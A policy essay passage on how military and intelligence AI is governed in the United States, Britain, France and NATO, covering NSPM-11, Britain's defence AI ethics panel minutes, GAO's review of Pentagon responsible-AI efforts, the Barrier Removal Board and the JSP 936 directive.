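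Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 as a turn towards caution. That is reasonable if the comparison is with the administration's first policy, which told officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI, but NSPM-11 is much looser than the 2024 framework. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), complains that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. EPIC also objects that the text refers to the privacy of American "citizens", when noncitizens in the country have rights too. The wording is careless at best, but the ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens, and a memorandum cannot override the Constitution.

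NSPM-11 names nobody outside the chain of command to check compliance. Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for compliance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) contrasts this with the memorandum's firmer provisions on purchasing. An agency head who makes an exception to keep a supplier that has repeatedly acted against the policy must tell two White House advisers in writing within 30 days. The memorandum creates no such duty to report a breach of the surveillance ban, although older law requires the president to report illegal intelligence activity to the congressional intelligence committees. A general can discipline a colonel who misuses AI, but an agency head who wants the misuse answers only to the president under this memorandum.

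More rules may be coming. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The Pentagon had the same deadline to update its directive on autonomous weapons. As of early December, neither document appears to be public. The committee is hardly an outside check, since several of its members use the systems that the policy would govern. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it and that its members include the Pentagon, the NSA, OMB and the office of the director of national intelligence.

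Departments can loosen their own rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised Department of Homeland Security directive that covers both national security systems and ordinary ones. The directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, "including prohibited uses", if the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy. The 2024 framework, with its nine bans, would have been part of that governmentwide policy. For national security systems, the limit on waivers now depends largely on what the missing policy contains.

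### Systems that nobody lists

An oversight body can examine only the systems it knows about, however wide its mandate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI left out classified activities. Officials said later phases would address this. GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a roadmap for giving Congress and its own decision makers a complete and accurate inventory. It later closed the recommendation as implemented because the Pentagon had given OMB a high-level roadmap with milestones and estimated completion dates. In its reasons for closing the recommendation, GAO did not mention a finished inventory that includes classified work.

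GAO also asked the Pentagon to define which parts of the department are responsible for what when they work together on AI. The Pentagon agreed in 2022, but in August 2026, after a reorganisation, officials said they expected to finish by April 2027. Until then, an overseer who finds a system missing from the list may have trouble finding out who was responsible for adding it.

The Pentagon, which announced in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force, is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That total does not show how many secret programmes it includes. A tool can also be missing from an inventory because staff do not know that the software they bought contains AI.

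An agency can also keep a system out of review by calling it research. The 2024 framework did not govern basic or applied research unless the aim was to develop a particular application within the agency. It also did not govern controlled testing, or evaluations of a supplier's product that the agency did not otherwise use in its operations. These exclusions are sensible, because an agency could hardly do the required testing if it had to finish it before switching the system on.

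They are harder to apply in a war. Suppose the army sends a prototype of the targeting tool to a headquarters "for evaluation". Engineers record how it performs, while officers begin to use its list for real strikes. Officially, this is still a trial. The framework excluded testing only under "controlled testing conditions", so the tool should have come under the rules, but for that to happen, someone in the army would have had to admit that the trial had become an operation.

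OMB's inventory guidance has a better test for when research becomes use. Research counts as use when the AI significantly influences a decision about individuals or when an agency has approved its transfer into operations, and limited pilots count as well. The Council of Europe's convention likewise covers testing that could interfere with human rights, and the AI Act's exclusion for research does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. By any of these standards, the army's trial stopped being research when an officer first used the list to choose a target, but none of them applies to the trial because the tool is military.

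### Is the exemption justified?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason to exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies from AI laws. An adversary would learn from a public register what the NSA can recognise in an intercepted call and, by omission, what it can't. This justifies keeping the register from the public, but not from cleared inspectors. GAO issued a sensitive version of its inventory report in February 2022 and a public version the next month, with the sensitive information removed. A complete list of secret AI systems would be very valuable to a spy, and every extra reader adds some risk, so it is sensible to split the list up and limit who sees each part.

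European governments also rely on national competence, since the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court of Justice put some limits on this argument in a 2020 case that the campaign group Privacy International brought over British surveillance, holding that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. But that case was about phone and internet companies that had to hand over data, and the ruling has much less force where a state agency does the work itself with its own equipment. A better reply is that the treaty assigns oversight of an intelligence service to its own government, which is free to do it properly. Any member state could write the AI Act's testing rules into its own law on intelligence.

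In the United States, the corresponding argument is that the president commands the armed forces. Congress, however, funds them and can make rules for them. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, approves of much of NSPM-11 but argues in the article with Horowitz that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban into law, along with the memorandum's provisions on testing and accountability, and to fund independent evaluation. Others have proposed a separate AI body modelled on PCLOB.

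Officials can also argue that existing law covers military and intelligence AI. The AI Act's preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. OMB's M-25-21 says other policies govern national security systems and cites the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' ethical principles and the directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and the intelligence leadership wrote those documents and can rewrite them, as the president has now told the Pentagon to do with the directive.

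The law of war is more durable because a defence minister cannot amend it. It requires a commander to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. It does not require anyone to test software in conditions such as snow, keep logs or tell a legislature that the software exists. Without such tests, logs and disclosure, an investigator may be unable to show whether the commander did enough. Surveillance law has a similar weakness, as the NSA's telephone alert list showed.

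NSPM-11 argues mostly from the need for speed. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead with little regard for oversight. Delay can lead to deaths if the new tool is better than the old one. But the memorandum gives no example of a project that the 2024 rules delayed, and those rules already allowed waivers for critical operations. The president could have addressed delay by cutting back the tests while keeping the inventory, since an agency can list a system without having to wait for permission to use it.

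## Ethics panels that give advice

Defence ministries that are exempt from AI laws can still ask outsiders how they should use AI. Britain, France, the United States and NATO have all set up standing groups that do some of this work, but none of the groups can stop a project. Britain's group has the fullest public record. Minutes from eleven meetings between March 2021 and December 2025 show what the members saw, what they advised and sometimes what officials did next.

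### The British panel

The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on principles, policies and frameworks, according to its terms of reference from April 2020 (Ministry of Defence, 2020). The panel would have no authority to make decisions and no formal place in the ministry's governance. The ministry's most senior civil servant would chair the meetings and decide whether a conflict of interest disqualified a member. Members would join by invitation and meet for about two hours, no more than once a quarter. The ministry would keep minutes but not publish them.

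In June 2022 the panel had ten outside members and five officials. A later list from the Ministry of Defence (2024) has nine outside members and six officials. Most of the outside members are academics who work on AI or military ethics. The others include an executive of BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons.

The minutes give this record, with guest speakers left out of the attendance figures:

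| Date | Chair | Length | Outside members present | Redactions | What the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Permanent secretary | Not recorded | 10 | Some | Draft ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | Director general (acting) | Not recorded | 8 | Some | Revised principles, with example uses |
| 7 October 2021 | Second permanent secretary | Not recorded | 8 | Some | Plans for applying the principles |
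| 5 July 2022 | Second permanent secretary | Not recorded | 8 | Some | Applying the principles; the panel's future |
| 19 April 2023 | Director general | 2 hours | 6 | Heavy | Draft policy; a method for interpreting the principles |
| 15 September 2023 | Second permanent secretary | 2 hours | 7 | None | Findings from three ministry projects |
| 25 January 2024 | Second permanent secretary | Not recorded | 5 | None | A university project on drones for battlefield medics |
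| 24 May 2024 | Second permanent secretary | Not recorded | 5 | None | How two defence bodies apply the policy; urgent purchases |
| 26 September 2024 | Second permanent secretary | 2 hours | 7 | None | A risk-assessment toolkit and a training tool |
| 19 February 2025 | Second permanent secretary | 2 hours | 8 | None | Talks on AI agents |
| 3 December 2025 | Chief scientific adviser | 1.5 hours | 6 | None | Plans for a new policy; a talk on AI in targeting |

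At the first meeting, officials said the panel would settle into quarterly meetings, which would have meant about 20 by the end of 2025. If the meetings with no recorded length lasted two hours each, the panel has met for less than 22 hours in almost five years. This total understates members' work, because they also comment on drafts between meetings, but it is very little time for a technology that the ministry wants to use everywhere from the back office to the battlefield.

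The panel has mostly discussed policies. According to the minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023), it came closest to examining the ministry's own systems in September 2023, when members heard a summary of workshops that a government data-ethics centre had held with three project teams. The teams worked on surveillance and reconnaissance, command and control, and predicting the redeployment of service personnel. The centre reported that the teams took ethical risks seriously and needed more guidance on when to consider them. Members found the cases helpful. None of the eleven sets of minutes records the panel examining a ministry model, its test results or its logs.

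The other specific project came from a panel member, Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) records that he presented a research project on drones that would help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. The discussion covered automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily) and the difficulty of flying drones where an enemy jams communications. It was probably useful as a seminar, but it was not scrutiny of the ministry, since a civilian research funder was paying for the work and four universities were doing it.

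### From the minutes to the published principles

The panel's influence is easiest to see in the first of the Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) records that officials brought a draft of it, called "Humanity", to the first meeting. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, thought the wording risky because nobody could disagree with it. Moyes and another member found it unclear and said it overlapped with the law of war. A different member wanted it to mention military necessity. The ministry's chief scientific adviser objected to the phrase "where reasonably possible", which could cover many outcomes.

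Officials returned 25 days later with a new draft. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes of that meeting, members discussed whether the principle should focus less on the unique respect due to humans, so that it could cover matters such as environmental damage. They also discussed whether the ministry might have an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI.

The Ministry of Defence published the final version in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022. This version changed "Humanity" to "Human-Centricity", removed the phrase "where reasonably possible", and added mentions of environmental impacts and military necessity. It also added that there may be a strong ethical case for an AI system that leads to a more ethical outcome.

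The second principle changed in a similar way. Taddeo had said that responsibility and accountability differ and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. The draft principle of "Accountability" became "Responsibility", with accountability following from it. At least two members supported giving human control its own principle, but the ministry did not adopt this suggestion.

This is decent evidence that officials listened, but it does not prove that the panel caused each change. The early drafts are not public, and the ministry also consulted more than 100 other experts. Its officials also had their own doubts and had asked the panel whether "Humanity" differed enough from the law of war. The best evidence of the panel's influence is in the Ministry of Defence's minutes of October 2021, in which an official attributes "minor wording changes" to the panel's written comments.

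Better wording would not help much with the hypothetical tool that ranks targets for a commander. Under "Human-Centricity", the army would have to consider the tool's effects on people, including civilians near a target, but the principle gives no acceptable error rate. At the first meeting, Nick Colosimo, the BAE Systems executive, had asked for the principles to set out acceptable thresholds, weighing the chance and impact of a failure against the military need. The published principles direct project teams to set performance thresholds but contain none. Thresholds would be hard to set in a document that covers both payroll and missiles, but an engineer would need the document to provide them.

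The members did not always advise caution. In 2021, one told officials that the principles read like burdens and should present ethics as helping to make AI effective. The published policy includes a promise to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. In December 2025, the panel suggested that a new policy should focus on the ethical risks of not using AI, while keeping in mind problems such as automation bias.

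### How the minutes became public

During the panel's first two years, the public saw almost nothing of its work. In August 2023 the campaign group Drone Wars UK published the panel's terms of reference and the records of its first five meetings in *Military AI* (2023), after obtaining them under the Freedom of Information Act. The group complained that staff guidance was still in draft more than two years after the panel first met, that the ministry refused to publish the panel's papers, and that senior officials were losing interest and handing the chair to subordinates.

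The complaint about delay was fair, because the ministry did not issue its detailed AI rules, JSP 936, to staff until 2024, about two years after the principles. The claim about waning interest has less support, since the second permanent secretary chaired the next five meetings in a row and the panel met every four or five months until February 2025.

Taddeo, a member of the panel, had already described its work in April 2023 to the House of Lords committee conducting the *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) inquiry. She said officials took members' feedback very seriously, but members had so far only commented on drafts, and her own comments had been on specific points of wording. She wanted better records and more transparency, which she said came up at every meeting.

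She said that "this discussion" was an hour and a half long and that the experts in the room "did not even scratch the surface". She was more likely talking about the Lords hearing, which began at 10 am and was due to end at about 11.30, than about the panel, which had met for two hours eight days earlier. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* presents the remark as a criticism of the panel. Her point that such questions need more time still applies to the panel.

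The ministry then changed its position. At the September 2023 meeting, a month after the campaigners published the papers, officials said they wanted to release minutes routinely. The Lords committee recommended the same in December, and the minutes were public by May 2024. Members, campaigners and legislators all pressed for release, so the change can't be attributed to any one group.

Publication also made disagreement harder to see in the minutes. The April 2023 records are heavily redacted, but they still attribute some arguments to named people, such as Moyes's remark that there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". The minutes from September 2023 onward have no redactions, but they almost never identify who made which argument in discussion, and they read like documents written for release.

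An annual report might have included some of that disagreement. According to the Ministry of Defence's record, Lee suggested in April 2023 that any such report should include challenging voices, because it would be more credible if it looked less uniform. The panel agreed that September to work towards a transparency report. The January 2024 minutes mention "options" for one, but later minutes do not mention the subject.

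### Why the panel has no veto

In July 2022 the members discussed what the panel should become. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022) records a broad consensus for remaining a "community of expertise", which they thought would protect their independence and keep discussion flexible and open. They did not ask for a veto. Advisers are also harder to blame for decisions they have no power to approve, and at a later meeting Lee said that members should not be held accountable for the department's actions.

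Their other reason is less persuasive. According to the minutes, members would have to declare interests in companies they were associated with if the panel took on formal policymaking powers. But the terms of reference already required members to disclose conflicts of interest and committed the ministry to publishing them. In May 2024, more than three years after the first meeting, officials still had to contact members to compile the list, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes.

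Such a list would have been useful. Taddeo told the Lords that the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, funded part of her research. Later, a King's College London team led by another member, David Whetham, won a competitive Dstl contract to build an AI ethics training tool. Whetham presented it to the panel in September 2024, and the Ministry of Defence's minutes record the contract. A version now online, Dstl's *The UK's AI Principles*, warns users that it does not replace an ethical risk assessment. None of this suggests bad faith. Few people know both military ethics and machine learning, and the ministry funds some of the research they do. But some of the panel's members therefore advise the ministry while also receiving funding or contracts from it, and their advisory role is no reason to keep that off a public register.

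Taddeo told the Lords that the existing panel should stay advisory and that a second board, "with a stick, so to speak", should be able to veto or review operations. One of her papers, which officials reviewed during 2023, set out a method for a board with more power to decide. Such a board could consider how far a system may fall short of each ethical requirement, depending on how much harm the system could do, so a triage aid and a target-ranking tool would face different limits. In January 2024 officials said they were considering what to learn from the paper, but the minutes since then record no such board.

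A panel could also be more useful without new powers. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, which advises on AI in British civilian government, has an independent chair and 14 external members. Its chair, Tennison (2026), reported in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that the panel first met in March 2026 and by June had met again and begun advising individual projects, including a reusable AI service for government and AI tutors for pupils. The panel is a pilot and does not handle military secrets. But secrecy can't explain why an official chairs the defence panel, and members with security clearance could look at one or two real systems a year.

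### The long gap in 2025

The defence panel did not meet again for more than nine months after February 2025. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2025), officials intended to bring the next meeting an analysis of the "Responsible AI Assurance Statements" from across defence. The analysis might have given members their first broad view of whether staff were following the principles, but the minutes of that meeting, held in December, do not mention it.

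The ministry had been reorganising in the meantime and had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel, so the chief scientific adviser stood in. Members told officials that the ministry could do more to involve them and asked to meet more often. Officials promised a plan for regular meetings, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes. The panel had also gone more than nine months without meeting between July 2022 and April 2023.

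The December meeting produced advice directly relevant to the targeting tool. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explained that a false target in such software causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore what they see. Members added that AI used long before anyone picks a target can shape the decision unnoticed, and that armies should keep track of which systems fed into it. Such records would help an investigator after a bad strike. However, the meeting's recorded actions were to share a speech, draw up the plan for meetings and send in any further thoughts about policy. None required anyone to report back on whether British forces keep such records.

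The ministry does not appear to have published minutes of any panel meeting in 2026, although there was plenty for the panel to advise on. In June the government announced a taskforce to get AI to the armed forces quickly. The taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Those exemptions may not extend to the ethics rules, but the ministry could reasonably have consulted a panel set up to advise on governance. In August Britain agreed to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency to accompany the investment in military AI.

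### American, French and NATO advisers

The US Defense Innovation Board worked on AI ethics for a shorter time but had a larger effect. The Pentagon created it in 2016 to bring in outside ideas, mainly from technology companies and universities. Its first chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In October 2019, after about 15 months of consultation, the board voted in public to recommend five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five headings in February 2020.

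The board published its recommendations, so anyone can see what the Pentagon changed. The board wanted humans to remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted version leaves out "outcomes". The board also told the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people, and the Pentagon promised to "minimize" unintended bias. The change on bias is ordinary caution, since no engineer can promise to avoid all of it. Dropping "outcomes" matters more, because that word covered responsibility for results such as a strike on the wrong house. The British panel's work can't be compared in this way because no earlier version is public.

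The American principles also acquired some force. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in those weapons to be consistent with them. This made an outside board's advice an internal requirement, although the defense secretary can remove it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 rejects "utopian idealism" in its passage on responsible AI, and in the same month the department announced that it was merging the board with the older Defense Science Board. The principles still apply under the directive, but the Pentagon's overdue revision of it could change that.

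France's defence ethics committee mainly writes formal opinions. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, set it up in January 2020 with 18 civilian and military members. Its first published opinion, in December 2020, dealt with "augmented" soldiers, whose bodies or minds might be enhanced with drugs or implants. The committee accepted research into such enhancements but said the armed forces should not, for example, use any that take away a soldier's free will in combat or make it hard to return to civilian life.

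In April 2021 the committee published its opinion on autonomous weapons. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act outside the chain of command, and accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders kept control. The rejection required little of the ministry, because Parly had already ruled out "killer robots" in 2019. The distinction between the two types of weapon was more useful, and in 2022 France and several other European countries proposed a similar one at the United Nations, which would ban one group of weapons and regulate the other. The committee may well have helped to shape that position, but French diplomats had been working on the subject for years, so its contribution is uncertain.

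French opinions are easier to judge than British minutes in that each gives a conclusion and the reasons for it, but they reveal less about who disagreed or what officials had asked for. Like the British panel, the French committee advises on categories of technology, and no particular weapon needs its approval to be fielded.

Allied governments agreed in October 2022 to create NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put NATO's principles for responsible AI into practice. Its members represent those governments, so it is a place for allies to agree on standards and hardly counts as civilian oversight. Its main early task was to produce a certification standard that would let developers show that a system met the principles. NATO aimed to finish the standard by the end of 2023. In January 2024 officials told the British panel only that the board had "made progress" towards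 it, and none of the panel's later minutes report a finished standard. The board could become more powerful than any of the advisory panels if armies had to hold a certificate before sharing a system with allies, but it would have much less influence if certificates were voluntary.

### Is this ethics washing?

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible, or to hold off binding rules, without changing what one does. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge about a European Commission expert group on which he had served. He had helped to draft "red lines" for AI, including one against lethal autonomous weapons, and said they were dropped from the final guidelines under pressure from industry. In 2023 members of the British panel recommended workshops with project teams, partly to guard against ethics washing.

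Defenders of advisory panels usually argue that early advice takes little effort and can influence many projects. An adviser who improves a rule affects every project under it, whereas a board with a veto has to examine each project separately, often after engineers have spent years on it. The Pentagon's principles are the best example, since a few paragraphs from an outside board ended up in the rules for autonomous weapons. In Britain, panel members commented on the draft toolkit for assessing ethical risks and asked who would keep each project's risk log up to date. A log that nobody updates would be useless, and raising the problem at the drafting stage takes almost no effort.

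This defence works only if officials ask early and the rules then affect projects. British officials asked early in 2021, when members saw the principles in draft and the text changed. They did so less reliably afterwards. In May 2024 officials told the panel that they wanted its views on carrying out JSP 936 rather than on the text, which staff were already using. Members may have seen an earlier draft in 2023, but the title of the policy paper they discussed then is redacted. The minutes do not name any project that the panel's advice changed. West Midlands Police's advisory committee had no veto either, but it looked at individual models, and the developers of one removed a questionable set of stop-and-search records.

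The British panel looks genuine, since its members raised real problems, asked repeatedly for openness and include a campaigner who wants tighter limits on weapons. The ministry's use of the panel is more open to the accusation of being a sham. In February 2024, the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* cited the creation of an "independent expert panel" as a sign of British leadership in transparency. An official chaired that panel, the ministry chose its members, and its minutes were still unpublished. The response also said that autonomous weapons were already within the panel's remit, although the ministry's 2022 policy says the panel had no part in making policy on lethal ones. The ministry's web page calls the panel "a key component" of Britain's commitment to safe military AI, but the panel met only once in the last ten months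 of one year, which is probably too seldom for such an important body.

Bovens's test of accountability includes a requirement that an agency explain itself, which the panel lacks. The ministry could partly meet this requirement, without giving anyone a veto, by answering each recommendation in writing, with reasons for any refusal, and publishing the answers with the minutes. Under this arrangement, the ministry would have had to explain why it never made human control a separate principle.

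## Responsible-AI offices inside defence ministries

Ethical principles change a military AI system only if somebody writes them into its requirements, contract and tests. The Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence have both given this job to their own staff. These staff work for the ministry whose systems they check, and its leaders can overrule them, so this is not civilian oversight. But they can see classified projects while the design is still easy to change. The British ethics panel's minutes contain no record of the panel doing this.

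A responsible-AI office has its best opportunity to influence a system when the ministry buys it. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide procurement into six phases, from assessing what the forces need to a final review. An army that needs its targeting tool to work in snow should specify this in the second phase, when it writes technical requirements that it can test and put into a contract. Adding requirements later can mean an expensive rebuild. Even after interviewing government officials and holding a closed workshop, Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases carry out their commitments on responsible AI.

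### The Pentagon's tenets, division and council

In May 2021, 15 months after it adopted five ethical principles for AI, the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for putting them into practice:

| Tenet | What the Pentagon undertook to do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up structures for oversight and accountability | All stages |
| Warfighter trust | Train users and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring | Testing and fielding |
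| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Give project teams tools and guidance for managing risk | Development and buying |
| Requirements validation | Include responsible AI in the requirements for AI systems | Requirements |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with allies, companies and universities | Outside individual projects |
| Workforce | Recruit and train people who understand responsible AI | All stages |

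A year later the Pentagon turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, with 64 efforts. It put its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in charge of coordinating the plan and tracking progress. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division helps project teams follow the tenets. It also set up a Working Council, in which officials from the military services and defence agencies share problems and methods.

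Under the tenet on requirements, the army would specify how often the hypothetical targeting tool may mistake a house for a weapons store. The tenet on trust would require testers to measure that error rate in realistic conditions, and someone to keep monitoring it after a headquarters received the tool.

The tenets are not compulsory. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the subject, points out in KJZZ's report that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". A project manager can therefore skip a tenet without breaking a binding rule, unless a rule such as the directive on autonomous weapons covers the same point. Nothing in the published accounts of GAO's review suggests that the division or the council can stop a project.

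### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026, following a request in a Senate report on the 2025 defence bill. GAO examined the Pentagon's central arrangements and surveyed ten components (military services, agencies and other parts of the department) about one AI use case each. The use cases included tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

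As of April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of its 64 efforts, according to Military Times. Finishing the other 35 is real progress, but a minor guidance note counts as much as a testing framework in that total.

The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. With more than 300 AI projects under way, that is over 100 per person. Even a full staff would have had more than 30 each, too many to examine closely, so the division has to rely on the project teams. Officials at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office told the Government Accountability Office they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was restructuring.

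The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed this to other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased. According to ExecutiveGov, the council could, for example, help resolve differing interpretations of the responsible AI guidance. The council still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

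The council stopped meeting while President Biden was still in office, so not all of this can be blamed on the current administration's enthusiasm for speed. The vacancies have more to do with recent decisions. In August 2025 the deputy defense secretary, who had overseen the CDAO directly, transferred it to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that it had let the office work faster and concentrate on delivering tools. Both could be right, since an office can deliver more software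 while its few responsible-AI staff lose influence.

The survey of projects was more encouraging. Most respondents reported at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets, and six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. But four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage. That may excuse a missing monitoring plan, but it is a weaker excuse for the mismatched requirements, because teams normally write requirements early and then use them to shape the contract.

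Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole Pentagon, and GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had some reason to exaggerate the steps they had taken and little reason to invent a failure. Their admissions are therefore probably more reliable than their claims of progress. None of their answers shows how often a system makes mistakes.

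The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report came out. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations, including the one on defining responsibilities for joint AI work.

### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already begun to change the system GAO was reviewing. In a six-page strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects", one of which will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The CDAO must track a wider group of AI efforts and rank them "by speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it contributes to missions. The strategy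 contains no measure of how often a system is wrong or whether a project follows the tenets.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release and has made this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time to repeat the tests after each update.

Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering, who now also supervises the CDAO, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning the Pentagon's own rules but not acts of Congress, and can refer other obstacles to more senior officials.

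The board can clearly waive testing rules, because the strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, along with contracting rules and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. It cannot waive every test, since federal law requires operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production. But that law might never apply to a modest software contract, in which case the board could waive most of the tests on the targeting tool.

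The strategy does not name ethics rules as blockers, and it does not cancel the ethical principles or the tenets. But neither is a statute, and the list of blockers ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so on a plain reading the board could waive both. Waiving the tenets would change little, since project managers can already ignore them. The directive on autonomous weapons is also a departmental rule, but it has its own procedure, under which the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The strategy does not explain whether the board could bypass that procedure.

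The board's power to waive rules was later limited by NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which keeps a general duty to test AI systems. The memorandum is not a statute either, but an under secretary presumably cannot waive an order from the president. The Pentagon therefore must still test its AI systems, although the board may be able to waive many of the detailed rules about how.

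The strategy does not require the board to give reasons for a waiver, publish it or tell Congress, though its classified annexes may add such requirements. The 2024 framework for national security AI had required written reasons for each waiver and publication of the yearly total.

Hegseth has also narrowed the meaning of responsible AI. In a speech three days after the strategy, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he defined it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". He said the days of "equitable AI" were gone, although "equitable" is still one of the Pentagon's five principles. The strategy likewise requires AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy also leaves the older guidance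 on human control in place, so commanders may differ over what still applies. If the law is the only standard, nobody has to consider whether an officer should approve forty targets in an hour, as long as doing so is legal.

The law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". It also argues that the Pentagon is giving officials wider power to waive rules while losing the procurement staff who understand them. The Responsible AI Division's seven empty posts fit this pattern. Such vacancies matter because a board deciding whether to drop a test needs someone who can explain what the test was for.

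The board could also do some good by waiving duplicate checks. If the Navy has already checked that a program is secure, making the Army repeat the check may waste months, and the strategy encourages the services to accept one another's approvals. However, waiving the only test that would have caught an error would also count as removing a barrier.

### Britain's named officers

Britain has made ethical review compulsory for its armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommended practice. Project teams must assess ethical risks at the start, and again if a change in the project alters the risk. If a system is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, staff must safely halt it until they can manage the problem.

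The risk rating determines who has to approve the project. The Army or another defence organisation can approve a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk goes to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. A severe or critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary (one of the ministry's most senior civil servants) or, exceptionally, to a minister.

According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, the British directive covers software that recognises objects in surveillance footage and tools that support decisions, but not low-risk office programs. A British version of the targeting tool would therefore need a risk assessment even though a person makes the final decision. In the United States, having a person make that decision might keep the tool outside the directive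 on autonomous weapons.

The weakest part of the British system is that teams rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. Suppose a team thinks the targeting tool is a critical risk on its own but will be only a moderate one because a commander checks every target. The Army can then approve it without asking anyone higher up. If the commander is in fact approving a target every 90 seconds, the safeguard has failed and the rating is wrong. JSP 936 gives "special attention" to AI used in attacks, but the level of risk still determines whether such a project goes to the ministry's central AI policy unit.

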